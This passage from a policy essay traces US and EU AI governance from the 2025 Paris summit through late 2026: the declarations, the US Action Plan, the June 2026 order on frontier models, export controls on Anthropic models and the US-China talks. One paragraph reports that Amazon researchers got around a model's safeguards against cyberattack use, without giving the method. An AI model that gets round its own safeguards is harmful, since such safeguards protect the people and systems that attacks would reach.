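Europe and the United States disagreed less than the two refusals to sign suggested. Speaking straight after Vance, von der Leyen did not defend strict regulation. She promised less bureaucracy and said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs". She also announced a plan to raise €200 billion, with €150 billion already pledged by companies and investors and €50 billion to come from the European Commission. Part of the money would build four "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI models, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Macron also promised less bureaucracy in his closing address, but argued that people will reject AI they do not trust: "We need these rules for AI to move forward".

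The fact-checking charity Full Fact said Britain's refusal to sign risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, found it hard to identify what the British government disagreed with in the statement. Alexandra Reeve Givens, the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, criticised Vance's position more than the refusals to sign. She said that when AI helps decide who gets a job or a loan, "the stakes are too high to shrug off the risks".

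Other critics thought the declaration did too little about safety, whereas the Americans reportedly thought it involved too much international cooperation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it considered the text extremely vague and unambitious. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, said the statement failed to build on the safety commitments of previous summits and offered no tools for holding companies accountable. Because a government could refuse to sign for either reason, a missing signature alone is poor evidence of what it thinks about AI risk.

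A few people thought the signatures were not what mattered. Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, said events that produce institutions and money count for more than statements, and pointed to Current AI, the foundation for public-interest AI launched at the summit, and to a coalition on sustainable AI. By late February the coalition had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies but only ten countries, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Some European officials told CSIS they might ask for the summits to end so that governments could concentrate on existing work at the UN and elsewhere.

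### Both sign in New Delhi

The United States and Britain both endorsed the declaration at the next summit, which India hosted in February 2026. The text of the AI Impact Summit (2026) on the website of the Indian embassy in Belgrade lists them among 87 countries, along with China, Russia and Iran, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. As in Paris, the total rose as more names came in. The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported 86 countries, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave 91 countries and organisations.

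Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the American signature on the New Delhi declaration may show some openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. But the Paris declaration was also non-binding, so legal form cannot explain why the United States signed one and refused the other. The contents are a better explanation, because the New Delhi text left out nearly everything to which the Americans had reportedly objected in Paris. It does not contain the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "human rights" or "governance", and its participants made no commitment to any UN process. They promised to respect "national sovereignty" and used the word "voluntary" ten times, compared with once in the Paris text.

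A short section of the declaration on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures and "appropriate policy frameworks", and introduces a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. The Star reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

Speaking for the American delegation, Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He credited Vance with having tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", but doubted that the summits' name changes were much more than cosmetic. He accused the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had promised to start, of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He called climate and equity "obsessions" that become excuses for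 bureaucracy and centralisation.

Kratsios did not oppose all regulation. He said that the public would trust AI only if policy safeguarded its interests, but that governance "must be local" and that rules for particular uses and industries worked best. He also urged countries not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic", although his government endorsed the summit's declaration, which was wholly voluntary. Neither his speech nor the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) mentions the declaration. Both focus on a programme to export American AI, which offers new loans to buyers and provides volunteers to help poorer countries use it.

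Britain's signature in New Delhi is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing in Paris. The New Delhi text has nothing on global governance, and the participants agreed on little about security beyond its importance. Ministers may have seen no need for clarity about governance arrangements that were no longer being proposed. But if weak language on security was enough to keep Britain from signing in Paris, it should have been enough in New Delhi too. Britain's decision to sign there makes it more likely, but does not prove, that the American position influenced its refusal in 2025.

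## Has government policy followed the speech?

In 2025 the Trump administration largely did what Vance had described in Paris. It published a plan for growth, dropped the word "safety" from the name of its main testing body and tried to stop states from regulating AI. But in June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another. The EU also moved to loosen its AI rules after the speech, mostly for its own reasons.

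### Growth first, with some testing

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute, set up under Biden to study AI risks, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of regulation imposed "under the guise of national security". He told the centre to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, much as Vance had warned governments against "tightening the screws". But he also told it to keep testing AI systems for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that work on safety and vulnerabilities would continue despite the new name.

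On 23 July, the White House published the plan that Trump had ordered in January, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Like Vance, it calls for more power plants and chip factories, and training for workers.

Vance had left open who decides whether a model is biased. The plan also partly settles this, by having the government judge the models it buys. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, federal agencies would buy only language models that are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and Trump signed an order to that effect the same day. The plan also calls for deleting references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risks, although CSET points out that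 the guide does not specifically mention misinformation.

The plan goes further on safety than the speech did. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists evaluations, national security assessments, biosecurity and research on interpretability (how models arrive at their outputs) among the plan's priorities. Vance mentioned none of these in Paris. But the plan applies mainly to the government and does not require developers to test models before release.

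The administration soon applied the same argument to American states, which Vance had not mentioned in Paris. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Lutnick all supported the ban, according to The Information. Several Republican senators opposed it, as did the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, who called it a giveaway to technology companies. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

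The Information found Vance "noticeably absent" from this debate and quoted him as saying, "I could go both ways on this." The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (2026) describes him as a go-between for the ban's supporters and its opponents among Trump's allies. Neither account shows him fighting for the ban, and both may be right, since a mediator has reason not to take sides in public.

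In December 2025 Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. He signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and California's SB 53 took effect the next month.

### Case-by-case control in 2026

Concern about hacking changed the administration's approach. In April 2026, after a White House briefing on Anthropic's Mythos model, Vance held a call with the heads of the biggest AI companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that he warned that models able to find software vulnerabilities on their own could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and said, "We all need to work together on this." The newspaper traces the administration's later response to this call. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned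 tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) describes a call a week before the model came out, with somewhat different participants, so there may have been two calls.

The administration also asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more companies. About 40 already had access, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. In May Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the oversight under discussion to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. The comparison alarmed the administration's free-market allies. David Sacks, the investor who had led its hands-off policy, said people were treating the matter "like some existential threat", and he did not think it was one.

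Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the event. His stated reason was that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and he did not want to risk that lead (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft would have asked developers to share certain models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The final version reduced this to 30 days (Arnold & Porter, 2026, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*).

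Trump signed the order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process would work as follows:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
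4. Developers and the government together choose the partners that get it early.

All of this is voluntary for the companies, and Trump stated that nothing in this section of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

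Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on two Anthropic models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks, and researchers at Amazon found a way around them. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

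Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), which drew on Reuters' copy of the letter. Anthropic considered the weakness minor and said other companies' models had it too.

The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis. In three published opinions since 2009, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the letter exceeded the government's powers. A senior Commerce official later told a House committee that other agencies had not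 reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the rule for Mythos 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department ended the controls altogether, eighteen days after they began (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to release it only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that around 20 companies got access first. The administration had lifted the limits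 by 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although a White House official denied having given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company had never needed one.

Vance helped raise the alarm in April, but there is no public evidence that he had a part in the June decisions. Lutnick signed the letters, Amazon took its warning to Bessent, and Trump's order gave the Vice President no task. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), a guide to who was running AI policy that month, does not mention him.

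### Did the interventions break with Paris?

Many observers thought policy had departed from the speech. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the Anthropic letter a "remarkable contrast" with the administration's earlier approach to exporting AI models. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants stronger rules, had already welcomed "a fundamental shift" in May. In Paris, Vance had opposed precaution, yet holding back GPT-5.6 before anyone had misused it was a precaution. He had also promised that America would be the partner of choice for foreign countries and businesses, but Lutnick's letter treated users in London and Paris the same as users in Moscow.

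Others can point to Vance's passage on authoritarian regimes, in which he promised to protect American AI from theft and misuse and to close adversaries' routes to dangerous capabilities. The letter's stated purpose was almost identical. Trump also repeated the Paris line in the June order, refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

The second reading explains why the administration acted but not how, since keeping a model from Chinese intelligence does not require blocking Canadians. The process also created a problem that Vance had warned about. When officials help choose the twenty companies that get a model first, those companies gain an advantage over competitors, and small firms are unlikely to be chosen. Published criteria would reduce that risk. Just Security argues that unless the government considers broader safety rules, it may have only private, one-off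 orders for dealing with models that worry officials. The administration's dislike of general regulation may therefore have made its interventions less predictable for the industry it wanted to protect.

### Trump's "hoax" and the talks with China

In September 2026, leading AI companies called for restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the industry should slow down to give companies and governments time to find and reduce the dangers. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and reports his view that safety techniques must stay ahead of what models can do.

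Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In the same post he boasted that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things. He left open that AI companies might need stopping but wanted to decide for himself when to stop them, which is roughly how the June interventions had worked.

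*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, sounded more cautious about AI than Trump. However, Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that after a summit that month, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China spoke in its account of keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that neither government included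 this agreement in its written statements. So far the talks have produced a communication channel and some shared language, but no published limit on any AI system.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Trump gave the White House's AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in October. By early December, Congress had passed no general law on frontier models. The FRONTIER Act was still a bill, and Anthropic was still revising its own draft. The voluntary process in the June order therefore remained the main federal arrangement for new models, along with any action the Commerce Department might take under export law.

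### Vance's own views since Paris

Vance had talked about the dangers of AI long before Mythos. In May 2025, three months after Paris, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "I don't know," he replied, according to the transcript in Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. He feared that Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" if America paused and China did not. He did not call a pause wrong in itself, and his objection would be much weaker if China agreed to pause too and each side could check on the other, though he did not discuss such a deal.

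He was still optimistic about jobs. He said that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work, and he expected AI to make lorry drivers' work safer and better paid. He worried much more about teenagers who form relationships with chatbots, and about a world "where there is no cybersecurity" and nobody's bank account is safe. He gave the chief executives a similar warning eleven months later, so Mythos seems to have made an existing worry urgent.

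In the same interview he said the American government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI, but the Catholic Church was. Gizmodo's *With the Flames of Hell Licking at His Feet, JD Vance Ponders* quotes him repeating the point to NBC in May 2026. That year he also told Air Force Academy graduates that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports his discomfort with a burial ceremony for a retired AI model and with people who ask AI for marital advice. He has not proposed a law to match these moral objections to how people use AI. In June The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) also found a gap between outlook and policy. It quoted Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School, who thought no country had a thought-out plan for AI's effects on the workforce.

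By September Vance was saying that the administration was worried about AI and wanted to regulate it "smartly", though he also suspected that AI companies' requests for rules were a "Trojan horse". He told reporters, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything." He now accepts the need for some regulation more openly than he did in Paris. But he did not say in Paris which rules he considered excessive, and he still has not said which ones would be smart.

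### Europe loosens its rules

On the day Vance spoke, the European Commission adopted a work programme that listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. This 2022 proposal would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to win compensation in court. Vance's speech that morning cannot have caused the decision, because the Commission prepares such programmes over months. The Commission said it listed the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on the text. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Financial Times that week that the EU was cutting rules to become more competitive, not because of American pressure.

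The larger change came in November 2025, when the Commission proposed to delay the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. Rules for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, due in August 2026, could be delayed until December 2027. Rules for AI built into products such as medical devices could be delayed until August 2028. The Commission attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards that companies needed to comply.

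Some evidence suggests American influence. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules harmed American technology companies. In November the Financial Times reported that the Commission was planning the delay under pressure from large technology companies and the US government. Vance's speech was an early public example of that pressure, but nobody has shown that it changed a particular decision.

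Europeans had criticized heavy regulation before Vance's speech. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report for the European Commission that it was holding back European technology firms. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Mistral competes with the American firms Vance was defending, so it had its own reasons for wanting a pause.

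The Digital Services Act is a useful comparison because Vance attacked it by name and European industry had less reason to object to it. In December 2025 the Commission used that law to fine Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, despite Vance's public criticism. If American pressure were the main cause of Europe's retreat, the Commission would probably have given way on this law first.
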